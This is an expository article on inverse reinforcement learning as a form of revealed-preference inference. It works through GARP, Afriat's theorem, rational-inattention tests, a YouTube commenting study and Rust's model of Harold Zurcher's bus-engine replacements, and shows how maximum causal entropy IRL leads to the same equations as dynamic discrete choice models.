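# Inverse reinforcement learning as a revealed-preference method

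## What do inverse reinforcement learning and revealed preference try to infer?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. The methods take a record of behaviour, such as the turns a driver makes, and return a reward function, which assigns a number to the immediate payoff of every action in every situation. Revealed preference, an older approach from economics, infers what people prefer from what they choose. In its strongest form, it treats preferring something as the same thing as choosing it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the two approaches "similar in spirit".

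A woman drives to work every weekday, either over a bridge or along the river, and takes the river road nineteen times out of twenty. An observer who has watched her for a year can predict fairly well which way she will go tomorrow, but it is much less clear what else the observer can conclude. She may want to arrive as early as possible and expect queues at the bridge. She may know that the bridge is quicker but like the view along the river. Perhaps she chose the river road in her first week for a reason that no longer holds, and hasn't thought about it since. Or perhaps she believes the bridge would be better whenever she thinks about it, but takes the river road anyway. All of these explanations fit the record, but they have different implications for what she would do if the council put a toll on the river road, and for whether a navigation app that sent her along the river would be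 useful to her.

### The vocabulary of sequential choice

IRL researchers describe a situation like the driver's as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey IRL and its counterpart in economics, and their notation works for both. The states s are the situations the driver can be in: at home, at the bridge with traffic flowing, or at the bridge in a queue. The actions a are what she can do in each state. The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance that state s′ comes next when she takes action a in state s. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that this chance depends only on the present state and action, so the driver's history matters only as far as the state includes it. The reward function r(s, a), which economists call flow utility, gives the immediate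 payoff of taking action a in state s. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps for each step of delay. At β = 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts for 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. At home, the driver chooses the river with probability 0.95 and the bridge with probability 0.05. Economists who estimate these probabilities from data call them conditional choice probabilities and reserve the word "policy" for taxes and regulations.

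An agent who does as well as possible follows a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The value V(s) of a state is the largest such sum that the agent can expect from there on. It obeys an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the agent adds up, for each action, the payoff now and the discounted average value of the places the action may lead to; the value of the present state is the largest of these totals. The total for a single action, the expression in square brackets, is its action value, Q(s, a). An optimal agent always takes the action with the highest Q.

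A made-up example shows how action value differs from reward. The reward is minus the minutes spent on the road, and β is 0.9 per leg, which discounts steeply for a commute but makes the effect easy to see. The first leg towards the bridge takes 5 minutes. The second takes 10 if the bridge is clear and 50 if it is jammed, with even odds, so it averages 30. Each leg of the river road takes 15 minutes. The action value is therefore −5 + 0.9 × (−30) = −32 for the bridge and −15 + 0.9 × (−15) = −28.5 for the river road. A driver who cares only about minutes takes the river road, even though its first leg is slower.

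### The inverse problem

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, and a program searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a high total reward. Supplying the reward is easy for chess, where it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer has either the agent's whole policy or a sample of its paths through the states, and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treat the agent's preferences as unknown and the environment's dynamics as known.

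Suppose now that the bridge jams on only one morning in ten. Its second leg takes 14 minutes on average, and its action value rises to −5 + 0.9 × (−14) = −17.6, well above the river road's −28.5. A driver who cared only about time would switch. If the woman stays on the river road, and the observer assumes she is acting optimally, then the reward for setting out along the river must include something besides time, worth at least 10.9 minutes. The observer may call this a taste for the view. The figure depends on both the observer and the woman knowing how often the bridge jams.

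Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. One is the scientific task of finding out which reward function a natural system optimises. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. A biologist can model a bee as a reinforcement learner, but the model needs a reward function, and nobody knows in advance how a bee weighs nectar against the length of the flight or the risk of being eaten.

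The other use is in engineering, where people can often recognise good performance but cannot write a formula for it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an encyclopedia entry by Abbeel and Ng (2017), gives the example of driving, which involves trading off speed, following distance, lane changes, distance from the kerb and more. Engineers often spend a great deal of effort adjusting the weights on these factors until the optimal policy is the behaviour they want. IRL estimates the weights from people who already drive well. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 project that applied IRL to route choice. Its researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations computed from this function improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe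 the project is the largest published application of IRL.

These two uses set different standards of success. An engineer who wants a robot to drive well can accept any reward function that produces good driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. That result would not satisfy a biologist trying to explain the bee's behavior, or anyone trying to learn what the driver cares about from her mornings. Much of IRL's practical success is by the engineer's standard, so it is weak evidence that the method has found what the person values.

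### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

In imitation learning, also known as behavioural cloning, a program learns from pairs of states and actions to predict the action from the state, much as it might learn to label photographs. It does not infer a reward function. Rawat and Rust point out that this method does not require assuming the actions are optimal. They see the same division within economics, between models that summarise behaviour and models used to infer the preferences behind it.

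A copied policy is least useful when circumstances change. If the council opens a tunnel, the copy of the driver's policy contains nothing about tunnels. With her reward function and the tunnel's travel times, the observer can solve the Bellman equation again and predict whether she will use it. Rolland and colleagues give this as the attraction of IRL over imitation, and the same need is familiar in finance. To assess what a tax on financial transactions would do, they argue, an economist has to know investors' preferences for trading, because a record of how investors trade without the tax is not enough. But the observer does not always need to know what the driver wants. If the council had already raised and lowered a toll several times during the year, the record would show how she responds to it.

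To make these broader predictions, the observer must assume that the driver is maximising something. If she is driving out of habit, the copied policy still predicts her route correctly on ordinary mornings. But the observer has inferred a taste for river views that she doesn't have, so predictions about the tunnel based on that taste are unreliable.

### Revealed preference

The founders of modern consumer theory in the 1870s thought of utility as a feeling of pleasure, which they had no way to observe. By the middle of the twentieth century, economists had reduced utility to a ranking of options as better or worse, as the historian of economics D. Wade Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed basing consumer theory on observable choices and leaving out mental states such as preference and utility.

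Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain the basic idea with a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have had another for no more money. Her choice reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. In Samuelson's theory, she is consistent only if she does not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. On a strict reading, the driver is inconsistent unless something was different about the one morning in twenty when she took the bridge, since the river road was open as usual.

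The inverse question then came up several times, in fields that had little to do with one another:

- **1938:** Samuelson founds revealed preference theory. Hendrik Houthakker strengthens its consistency condition in 1950, and Sydney Afriat extends the theory to finite records of purchases in 1967.
- **1964:** Rudolf Kalman, a control theorist, asks which objectives would make a given rule for steering a system the optimal one. Engineers call this inverse optimal control, and Abbeel and Ng's encyclopedia entry lists the term as a synonym for IRL.
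- **1987:** John Rust extends Daniel McFadden's statistical model of one-off choices to people who look ahead. His work is a founding text of dynamic discrete choice, the economists' relative of IRL.
- **1998 and 2000:** Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, poses the problem for machine learning, and two years later he and Ng publish their algorithms.

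As late as 2022 Rolland and colleagues could write that economists had made little use of IRL in revealed preference analysis.

"Revealed preference theory" has come to mean more than one thing. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, describes a broad programme containing several sharply different theories. To judge what choices can show about values, we need to know whether someone is offering a research programme, a claim about evidence or a claim about what preferences are.

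Revealed preference research studies the conditions that choices must meet to fit a utility function, and ways to construct such a function from the choices. It began as an attempt to rid economics of utility, but ended up producing tools for estimating it. An economist typically fits a utility function to the choices people made in some situations, and uses it to predict their choices in others.

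The claim about evidence is that economists should draw only on choices, not on what people say about their preferences or on evidence from psychology and neuroscience. Many economists and most psychologists reject this claim, and people who reject it can still use every tool of the research programme.

The most fundamental claim is about what preferences are. On this view, saying that the driver prefers the river road just means that she would choose it in certain circumstances in which the bridge was also available. Her "preference" is a pattern in her choices, not a state of mind that produces them. Defenders of this claim usually confine it to economics, so an economist who holds it can still say in ordinary conversation that she prefers red wine and mean something about her tastes. If this claim is true, it supports the claim about evidence, since choices are the natural place to look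 for patterns of choice.

IRL continues the research programme without requiring either of the other claims. Engineers can add spoken corrections, ratings or questionnaires to the record of actions, and the wider task of estimating a reward function from any human behaviour or feedback is called reward inference. The usual wording in IRL even suggests the opposite of the claim about what preferences are. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis write that the agent has an unknown utility function "according to which it selects actions", which places utility behind the choices. An r(s, a) that reproduces the driver's mornings could be something she consults or a compact description of what she does. The equations fit both readings, and philosophers still disagree about which one suits economics.

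### Dispositions, judgements and welfare

Economists and computer scientists use "preference", "utility" and "reward" for at least three different things. A choice disposition is a tendency to choose one option over another in given circumstances, whether it comes from judgement, habit, craving or the position of a button on a screen. An evaluative ranking orders options by how good the person judges them to be, all things considered. Welfare is how well the person's life goes for her, and she can be wrong about it.

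In a simple case, a person's choice disposition, evaluative ranking and welfare agree. Someone who likes pears better than apples takes the pear, thinks it the better choice and is slightly better off for eating it. The three differ for a smoker who lights a cigarette nearly every evening after dinner and wishes she did not. She could also use a nicotine patch or go without, but she uses a patch only when the cigarettes have run out and hardly ever goes without. Her choice disposition therefore ranks the cigarette first, the patch second and nothing third. Her evaluative ranking is the reverse, since she says that stopping outright would be best, a patch second best and smoking worst. Now suppose that the patches would get her off nicotine within a few months, whereas stopping outright would make her miserable for a week and end in a relapse. Then the patch is best for her, even though she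 usually chooses the cigarette and thinks it would be best to stop outright.

A woman may smoke after dinner even though she thinks it best not to. If an IRL algorithm is given a year of her evenings and assumes that she acts optimally, it will return a reward function under which smoking is the best thing to do after dinner. Her tobacconist could use that function to plan his orders, but it is wrong about what she thinks best, and a friend who used it to decide what to bring her from the shop would harm her. The friend could find out what she thinks best by asking her, but even her answer would not lead him to nicotine patches.

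Observing more evenings like these would only make the estimate more precise. Other behaviour might help, but it also needs interpretation. On some Sundays she throws away the rest of the packet, as someone who ranks smoking last might do, but on Monday she chooses to buy another. An observer who treats Sunday's choice as an expression of her values and Monday's as a lapse needs a reason beyond the two choices themselves.

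## When can a record of choices be explained as maximising something?

An IRL algorithm that assumes people act optimally will return a reward function for the smoker whether or not she is maximising anything. Economists who study revealed preference first test whether any utility function could account for a person's choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) turns these tests into a form of IRL, in which the observer checks that the behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function before estimating what that function might be.

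### The generalised axiom

The economists' test compares purchases at different prices. On occasion t, the buyer faces a list of prices p_t and chooses a bundle of goods x_t. She spends p_t·x_t, the sum of each price times the quantity bought. Following Samuelson, economists infer that she likes x_t at least as much as any bundle x_s that would have cost no more at those prices (p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t). If x_s would have cost strictly less, she must like x_t more, because she could have bought x_s plus a little extra.

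These comparisons can form chains. A buyer may reveal that she likes Monday's bundle at least as much as Tuesday's, and Tuesday's at least as much as Wednesday's. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain leads from x_t to x_s, then x_t was not strictly cheaper than x_s on the day she bought x_s (p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s). GARP allows ties, which Samuelson's original condition did not. A buyer who faces the same prices and budget on two days may pick different bundles, as long as she spends the whole budget both times. Likewise, the driver who takes the bridge one morning in twenty could find the two routes equally good.

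Suppose a shop sells rice and beans. In the first week rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2, and a buyer takes 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans, or (2, 4). In the second week the prices have swapped, and she takes (4, 2). The cost of each bundle in each week is:

| Prices (rice, beans) | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| First week: (1, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| Second week: (2, 1) | 8 | 10 |

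She spent 10 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 8. Her first purchase therefore reveals that she likes (2, 4) more than (4, 2), and her second reveals the opposite. No utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit both purchases.

### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is the only condition an economist needs to check. A finite record of purchases satisfies it exactly when there is some utility function, increasing in every good, under which each purchase was the best the buyer could afford. His theorem also gives a recipe for such a function. The economist looks for two numbers for each purchase, U_t and a positive λ_t, such that for every pair of purchases

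U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t)

Here U_t is the utility of the bundle x_t, and λ_t is roughly the utility of one more unit of money on occasion t. The term p_t·(x_s − x_t) is how much more x_s would have cost than x_t on that occasion. The inequality therefore means that the utility of x_s can exceed that of x_t by at most the utility of that extra money.

At each purchase, the buyer of rice and beans took a bundle that cost 2 more than the other one. The inequalities become U_2 ≤ U_1 − 2λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 − 2λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive. With N purchases there are 2N unknown numbers and about N² inequalities. The inequalities are linear, so a computer can quickly find a solution or prove that none exists.

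When the inequalities have a solution, the economist can write down a utility function for every possible bundle, including bundles that the buyer never chose:

U(x) = min over t of [ U_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t) ]

Each purchase contributes one expression in square brackets, and the utility of x is the smallest of them. At x = x_t, the expression for purchase t equals U_t, and by Afriat's inequalities none of the others is smaller, so U(x_t) = U_t. Any other bundle the buyer could have afforded on occasion t costs no more than x_t, so the expression for t is at most U_t, and therefore no affordable bundle has a higher utility than the one she bought.

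The function from this recipe is always continuous and concave (each extra kilo adds no more utility than the last). So if any increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, one that is also continuous and concave fits too. Krishnamurthy points out that a finite record therefore cannot show that a buyer's true utility lacks these properties.

### Many utilities fit

If the same buyer had instead taken (4, 2) in the first week and (2, 4) in the second, she would have spent 8 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 10. Her purchases would reveal nothing about how she ranks the two bundles, since each week the one she didn't buy was beyond her budget. Afriat's inequalities become U_2 ≤ U_1 + 2λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 + 2λ_2. If both λs are 1, any two utilities that differ by no more than 2 satisfy both inequalities.

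For a bundle (r, b) of r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans, one solution gives the utility function min(r + 2b − 7, 2r + b − 8), which assigns 1 to (4, 2) and 0 to (2, 4). Another gives min(r + 2b − 8, 2r + b − 7), which assigns 0 to (4, 2) and 1 to (2, 4). Both functions explain everything she bought, but they rank these two bundles in opposite orders. The test yields a set of utility functions, and Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate, such as one from least squares, is not useful here.

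The set can still support predictions. Suppose both prices are 1 in the third week and the buyer has 6 to spend. If she took 5 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, she would be passing over (4, 2), which also costs 6. That would contradict her choice in the first week, when she spent 8 on (4, 2) although (5, 1) would have cost only 7, revealing that she likes (4, 2) more. Checking the other possibilities in the same way shows that she must take between 2 and 4 kilos of rice. The economist can predict this without knowing which of the two earlier bundles she likes more.

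With some budgets, a buyer's record will satisfy GARP whatever she chooses. If prices never change and her income rises every year, she can spend it all on rice one year and all on beans the next without violating GARP, because each new bundle costs more than she had to spend in any earlier year. Before treating a record that satisfies GARP as evidence of maximisation, an economist has to check that other choices from the same budgets would have violated it.

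In a long record from a real person, however, a few careless purchases are enough to make the record fail, so economists also measure how far it is from passing. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest fraction of the purchases that together satisfy GARP. For the buyer who failed, it is one half. For the Afriat index, economists count a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost less than a certain fraction of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. For her it is 0.8, which means she behaved like someone who maximises utility but may waste up to a fifth of her money.

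### A radar as a shopper

Krishnamurthy's main example is a "cognitive" radar, which adjusts its operation in response to what it detects. The observer is an adversary who flies drones that the radar tracks, and who wants to know whether the radar is maximising something. In one version, the radar divides its time among several drones, and each drone carries a detector that estimates its share. These shares replace the kilos of rice and beans. The "price" of a drone is how precisely the radar can already predict its movements. The observer controls this by flying the drone more or less erratically. A cap on average precision serves as the budget.

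Unlike an economist working from old receipts, the operators can set the prices by choosing their manoeuvres. They fly a series of manoeuvres, record how the radar divides its time, and check whether Afriat's inequalities have a solution. If they do, the operators can use the resulting set of utility functions to predict the radar's response to a new manoeuvre. When the measurements are noisy, a statistical version of the test limits the chance of rejecting a radar that does maximise utility. The operators can also choose manoeuvres that make a non-maximising radar less likely to pass.

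Krishnamurthy contrasts this with classical IRL, in which the observer watches passively and assumes that the agent is maximising. The radar test does, however, assume that an engineering model of how the radar tracks its targets is correct, because the radar's budget is derived from that model rather than observed like prices in a shop. If the model is wrong, a radar that is maximising something may fail the test. The radar's owners can also make its true utility function harder to identify. Krishnamurthy describes an algorithm that does this by slightly reducing tracking performance so that the radar's responses only just satisfy the inequalities.

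A radar that passes the test behaves as if it were maximising some utility function, and its operators' opponents can exploit that, but passing doesn't show that the radar judges one drone to be more worth watching than another. The same is true of people. A shopper who spends half her money on rice and half on beans every week because her mother did will pass at any prices, since her purchases are exactly those of someone who maximises the quantity of rice multiplied by the quantity of beans. Yet she may never have compared two bundles. A carer who shops from someone else's list may also pass, and then the utility function describes the tastes of the person who wrote the list.

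Failing Afriat's test doesn't show poor judgement either. The test assumes that the buyer has the same utility function for every purchase, so a person whose needs change from week to week can choose sensibly every time and still fail. The buyer who failed, for example, may have had guests in the second week who liked rice.

### Agents who pay for information

Unlike the shopper, who can see what she is buying, the driver doesn't know whether the bridge is jammed until she gets there, unless she checks. Economists call people "rationally inattentive" if they decide how much to find out by weighing the benefit against the effort. In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean gave a version of the revealed-preference test for such people. The analyst sees the true state of the world and the person's action, but not what the person learned before acting. The test needs at least two environments with different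 rewards, and the person's prior beliefs and the effort it takes to find things out must be the same in all of them.

Their first condition, "no improving action switches", concerns a single environment. Whenever the person takes an action a, replacing it every time with some other action b must not make her better off on average:

Σ p(x | a) [ u(x, a) − u(x, b) ] ≥ 0

The sum runs over the states x, and p(x | a) is how often each state holds when she takes action a. Suppose the driver cares only about travel time. The bridge takes 15 minutes when clear and 55 when jammed, and the river road always takes 30. If the bridge is clear on 80% of the mornings when she takes it, those trips average 23 minutes, and the river road would have been slower on average. If it is clear on only half of them, they average 35 minutes, and she would have saved time overall by taking the river road on all of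 those mornings.

The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares environments. Suppose the bridge is jammed on half of all mornings. If she studies the traffic cameras, she can always pick the faster road, and her trips average 22.5 minutes. With a quick glance, she picks correctly 80% of the time, and her trips average 26.5 minutes. Now suppose she studies the cameras on ordinary days but only glances at them on days when she has a meeting and every minute counts double. Swapping the two habits would cut her weighted travel time over one day of each kind from 75.5 to 71.5 minutes. If studying and glancing each take the same effort on both kinds of day, effort can't explain why she doesn't swap.

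Caplin and Dean proved that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient. Any utilities and attention costs that satisfy them explain the behaviour, and if none exist, no agent of this kind could have produced it.

In the driver's case, the conditions can rule out some records because her payoffs are known. If the analyst knows neither the payoffs nor the cost of attention, every record passes. The analyst can always assume that the driver values all outcomes equally and that attention is free, which makes every comparison a tie. Krishnamurthy excludes this trivial explanation by requiring the inequalities to hold with some margin.

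### The YouTube study

*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) applies Caplin and Dean's conditions to about 140,000 videos from 25,000 channels, with over 9 million users, between 2007 and 2015. The agents are groups of users, one for each of 18 video categories such as gaming or news. The state is whether a video had more than 10,000 views after one day. The action, recorded after two days, combines the number of comments (fewer than 100, or at least 100) with the overall balance of ratings (negative, neutral or positive), giving six possible actions.

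The researchers tested the categories in pairs. Ten of the 18, which together contain 90% of the videos, passed in every pairing with one another, and the other eight came close. The estimated utilities suggested that users prefer to comment on popular videos. When the researchers also required the cost of attention to follow Shannon's standard measure of information, only two categories passed exactly. When they dropped the condition on attention cycles, all 18 passed, but the mean squared error of the predictions rose from 2.45 to 3.85.

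A constant utility also satisfies the inequalities as the study states them, so the eight failures must depend on some further restriction in the computation. How much a pass or failure means depends on that restriction.

Hoiles and colleagues also report that the estimated utilities predict commenting behaviour with 83% accuracy. They numbered the six actions from 1 to 6, estimated utilities from 80% of the data, and compared the highest-utility action with the action most characteristic of each level of popularity in the remaining data. They made 18 comparisons, two for each of nine categories. The prediction was exactly right in 5 and within two steps in 15, and the 83% counts all 15 as correct. On their figures, predicting "4" every time would have been within two steps in 17. The number of steps also doesn't measure similarity very well, since action 3 (few comments, positive ratings)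 is next to action 4 (many comments, negative ratings).

More people see popular videos, so more people can comment on them, which explains the supposed preference for these videos more simply. Hoiles and colleagues found that the number of comments grows roughly as the number of views to the power 0.88. At that rate, a video with a hundred times the views would get about 58 times the comments, so each view is less likely to lead to a comment. The group does comment more on popular videos, but this is poor evidence that any particular user prefers commenting on them.

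### When any behaviour passes

In an MDP, an analyst can explain any behaviour as maximising reward unless something limits the choice of reward function. For any policy that specifies one action in each state, the analyst can set the reward to 1 when the agent follows the policy and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always follows the policy collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that departs from it once gets 0 now and at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 from then on. The policy is therefore optimal in every state.

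If the agent takes different actions in the same state at different times, the analyst can still explain its behaviour by giving a reward of 1 to every action it ever takes there. Models of noisy choice have the same problem. Rawat and Rust show that in the standard softmax model, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's observed probability always fits the behaviour perfectly.

An economist could use the same trick to show that the buyer who failed GARP was maximising something. She bought more of whichever food was more expensive, and a utility function that depends on prices as well as quantities could reward that. Such a function might even describe her correctly, if she thinks more expensive food is better. Afriat's test rules it out by requiring utility to depend only on the bundle and to rise with every good. These assumptions allow her purchases to count against the hypothesis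 that she is maximising something.

The corresponding restriction in an MDP is to attach rewards to states and not to actions. Suppose a caged bird hops back and forth between two perches all day. If the reward depends only on which perch the bird is on, and one perch has a higher reward, the bird should stay there. Its hopping can therefore be optimal only if the perches have equal rewards, in which case sitting still would be just as good. A biologist who allows a reward for hopping can explain the bird's behaviour, and may well be right, since birds need exercise. But she could have explained a motionless bird just as easily, with a reward for sitting still.

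## Is inverse reinforcement learning the same as structural estimation in economics?

A model in which the agent always takes the best action fails when a person does different things in the same situation, so economists and IRL researchers both needed a way to infer rewards from choices that vary. In structural estimation, economists estimate the preferences and beliefs that they assume generate behaviour, so that they can predict behaviour under changed conditions. They use dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models, such as Rust's, for repeated choices among a few actions. Maximum causal entropy IRL, the most popular form of IRL according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), starts from a different idea but leads to the same equations as DDC models.

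If an economist uses structural estimation and a computer scientist uses inverse reinforcement learning on the same record of an agent's choices, with the same assumptions about the reward, they will agree on the reward function given enough data. They may still disagree about how well off the agent is, because the equations don't specify why her choices vary.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

Harold Zurcher managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one for about $8,000. An old engine costs more to run and is more likely to break down on the road, which annoys passengers. Zurcher had some idea of how much an annoyed passenger mattered, but the company's accounts didn't include a figure for it. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), Rust set out to infer Zurcher's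 costs from his decisions, using records of 162 buses from 1974 to 1985. Rust called this the "inverse" problem.

The state is the mileage x since the last replacement. Keeping the engine gives a reward of −c(x), where the monthly cost c(x) rises with mileage and includes the passengers' annoyance. Replacing it resets x to zero and gives a reward of −RC − c(0), where RC is the price of the new engine less the scrap value of the old one.

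Some conclusions follow almost directly from the records. Replacing an engine cost about a quarter more on one group of newer buses than on an older group, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average. If he was minimising costs, the newer engines' running costs must have risen faster.

If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine of a given type at the same mileage. Zurcher replaced engines at between 82,400 and 387,300 miles, which Rust judged too wide a range for such a rule. The usual remedy was to add a random error to the predicted action. Rust objected that this was inconsistent because it assumed that Zurcher had solved an optimisation problem and then randomly departed from the solution. Rust assumed instead that Zurcher always made the best choice, but knew things that were not in the records. For example, he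 might have heard a knocking noise or had a mechanic free that week.

### Shocks that only the agent sees

In Rust's model, the reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a). The agent sees the shocks ε(a) before choosing, while the observer knows only their distribution. Rust also assumed that new shocks arrive every month and have no effect on later mileage or later shocks, so an engine that knocks in March is no more likely to knock in April than any other engine with the same mileage. He admitted that this was a strong assumption, but without it the calculation would have had to track the shocks as well as the mileage.

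The agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). Before she sees the shocks, the value of being in state s is the average of that maximum:

V(s) = E max over a of [ Q(s, a) + ε(a) ]

This average has a simple formula if the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. For a Gumbel shock with mean 0 and scale 1, the chance of a value below x is exp(−e^−(x+γ)), where γ is about 0.577. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the formula in a few lines. The maximum is below x only if every one of the totals is below x, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities:

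Π exp(−e^−(x − Q(s, a) + γ)) = exp(−e^−(x+γ) Σ e^Q(s, a))

The right-hand side is the distribution of a single Gumbel shock moved to the right by log Σ e^Q(s, a), where log is the natural logarithm. Since the shock itself has mean 0, the average of the maximum is

V(s) = log Σ e^Q(s, a)

The choice probabilities follow from this. Suppose Q(s, a) rises by a tiny amount. The agent gains that amount on the occasions when she chooses a, and nothing on the others. The rate at which V(s) rises with Q(s, a) is therefore the probability that she chooses a. Differentiating the logarithm gives

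π(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. This is the softmax or logit choice rule. If the shocks have scale σ instead of 1, every Q in the rule becomes Q/σ, and as σ shrinks towards zero the agent comes closer to always taking the action with the highest Q.

Substituting the definition of Q into the formula for V gives the "soft" Bellman equation:

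V(s) = log Σ exp[ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The outer sum is over actions and the inner sum is over next states. This equation replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of a sum.

### The same equations from maximum entropy

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) derives these equations without any shocks. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(s, a), where the features φ(s, a) are quantities the reward might depend on and the weights θ are unknown. For Zurcher, one feature could be whether he replaces the engine this month, and another could be the engine's mileage if he keeps it. Any policy with the same expected discounted feature totals as the expert's earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Usually no optimal policy has exactly those totals, but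 many policies that randomise between actions do.

To choose among them, Ziebart and colleagues use a principle due to the physicist Edwin Jaynes. When several probability distributions fit the known facts, Jaynes recommended the one with the highest entropy, because it commits the analyst to the least beyond those facts. The entropy of a policy in one state is

H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

The entropy of a choice is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and log 2, or 0.693, if she chooses between two actions by tossing a coin. Causal entropy is the sum of these entropies over time, each calculated from what the agent knows when she acts. An earlier version of the method, from 2008, used the entropy of whole paths. That measure also includes the randomness of the environment, so the method favoured actions with unpredictable results.

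The task is now to maximise causal entropy while matching the expert's feature totals. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each feature total that has to match. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximise becomes

E Σ β^t [ θ·φ(s_t, a_t) + H(π(· | s_t)) ]

where θ now stands for the multipliers. This is the problem of an agent who earns the reward θ·φ and a bonus for acting unpredictably. The multipliers have become the weights of a reward function, although nobody has yet assumed that the expert maximises anything.

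In a single state, the agent chooses probabilities q_a to maximise the objective Σ q_a Q(s, a) − Σ q_a log q_a. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another doesn't change the objective, so Q(s, a) − log q_a must be the same for every action. Therefore q_a is proportional to e^Q(s, a), which is the softmax rule. Putting these probabilities back into the objective gives log Σ e^Q(s, a), the same value as in Rust's model. Kang states as a theorem that, with shocks of mean 0 and scale 1 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the same reward function and discount factor produce the same action values, policy and distribution of observed paths in both models.

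The two derivations agree because the agent tends to pick an action when its shock is high. When she picks action a in state s, its shock averages −log π(a | s). This average is larger for actions she rarely takes, because she chooses them only when their shock is large. Averaged over all her choices in that state, the shock is −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is the entropy. The entropy bonus in one model therefore equals the average hidden reward in the other, as Rawat and Rust point out.

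### Fitting the reward function

In both traditions, researchers can look for the reward weights that make the observed choices most probable. The softmax rule gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The slope of Q(s, a) with respect to a feature's weight is the amount of that feature the agent can expect after taking a, and the slope of V(s) is the amount she could expect before choosing. The slope of log π(a | s) is therefore the change in the expected amount when she chooses a.

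Adding these changes along a path, with later steps discounted, makes the intermediate forecasts cancel, since each one consists of the feature at that step plus the discounted forecast for the next. Once luck in the transitions has averaged out, what remains is

slope of the log-likelihood = observed feature total − predicted feature total

The cancellation requires discounting each step's log-probability the same way as the rewards. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) defines the likelihood this way. Economists usually weight every month equally instead. This can change the estimate in a small sample, but if the model is right, both weightings would give the same answer with unlimited data.

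Suppose that, leaving discounting aside, a first guess at the costs predicts 80 engine replacements and Zurcher made 60. The weight on a replacement is minus its cost, and the slope for that weight is 60 − 80 = −20. The algorithm therefore lowers the weight, which raises the estimated cost of replacement, and solves the model again. It stops when the model predicts 60 replacements, and the fitted policy then satisfies the condition that Ziebart and colleagues imposed from the start.

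Rust's nested fixed point algorithm has two loops. The outer loop proposes a set of costs, and the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for them. Rust estimated the costs from 104 of the buses, with mileage divided into 90 bands, and each evaluation of the likelihood took about four minutes on an IBM PC. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrects data-processing discrepancies and finds only modest differences in his estimates. The original maximum entropy algorithm has the same two loops. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation, and a forward pass computes the feature totals the resulting policy would produce. The algorithm then adjusts the weights by the difference between the observed and predicted totals.

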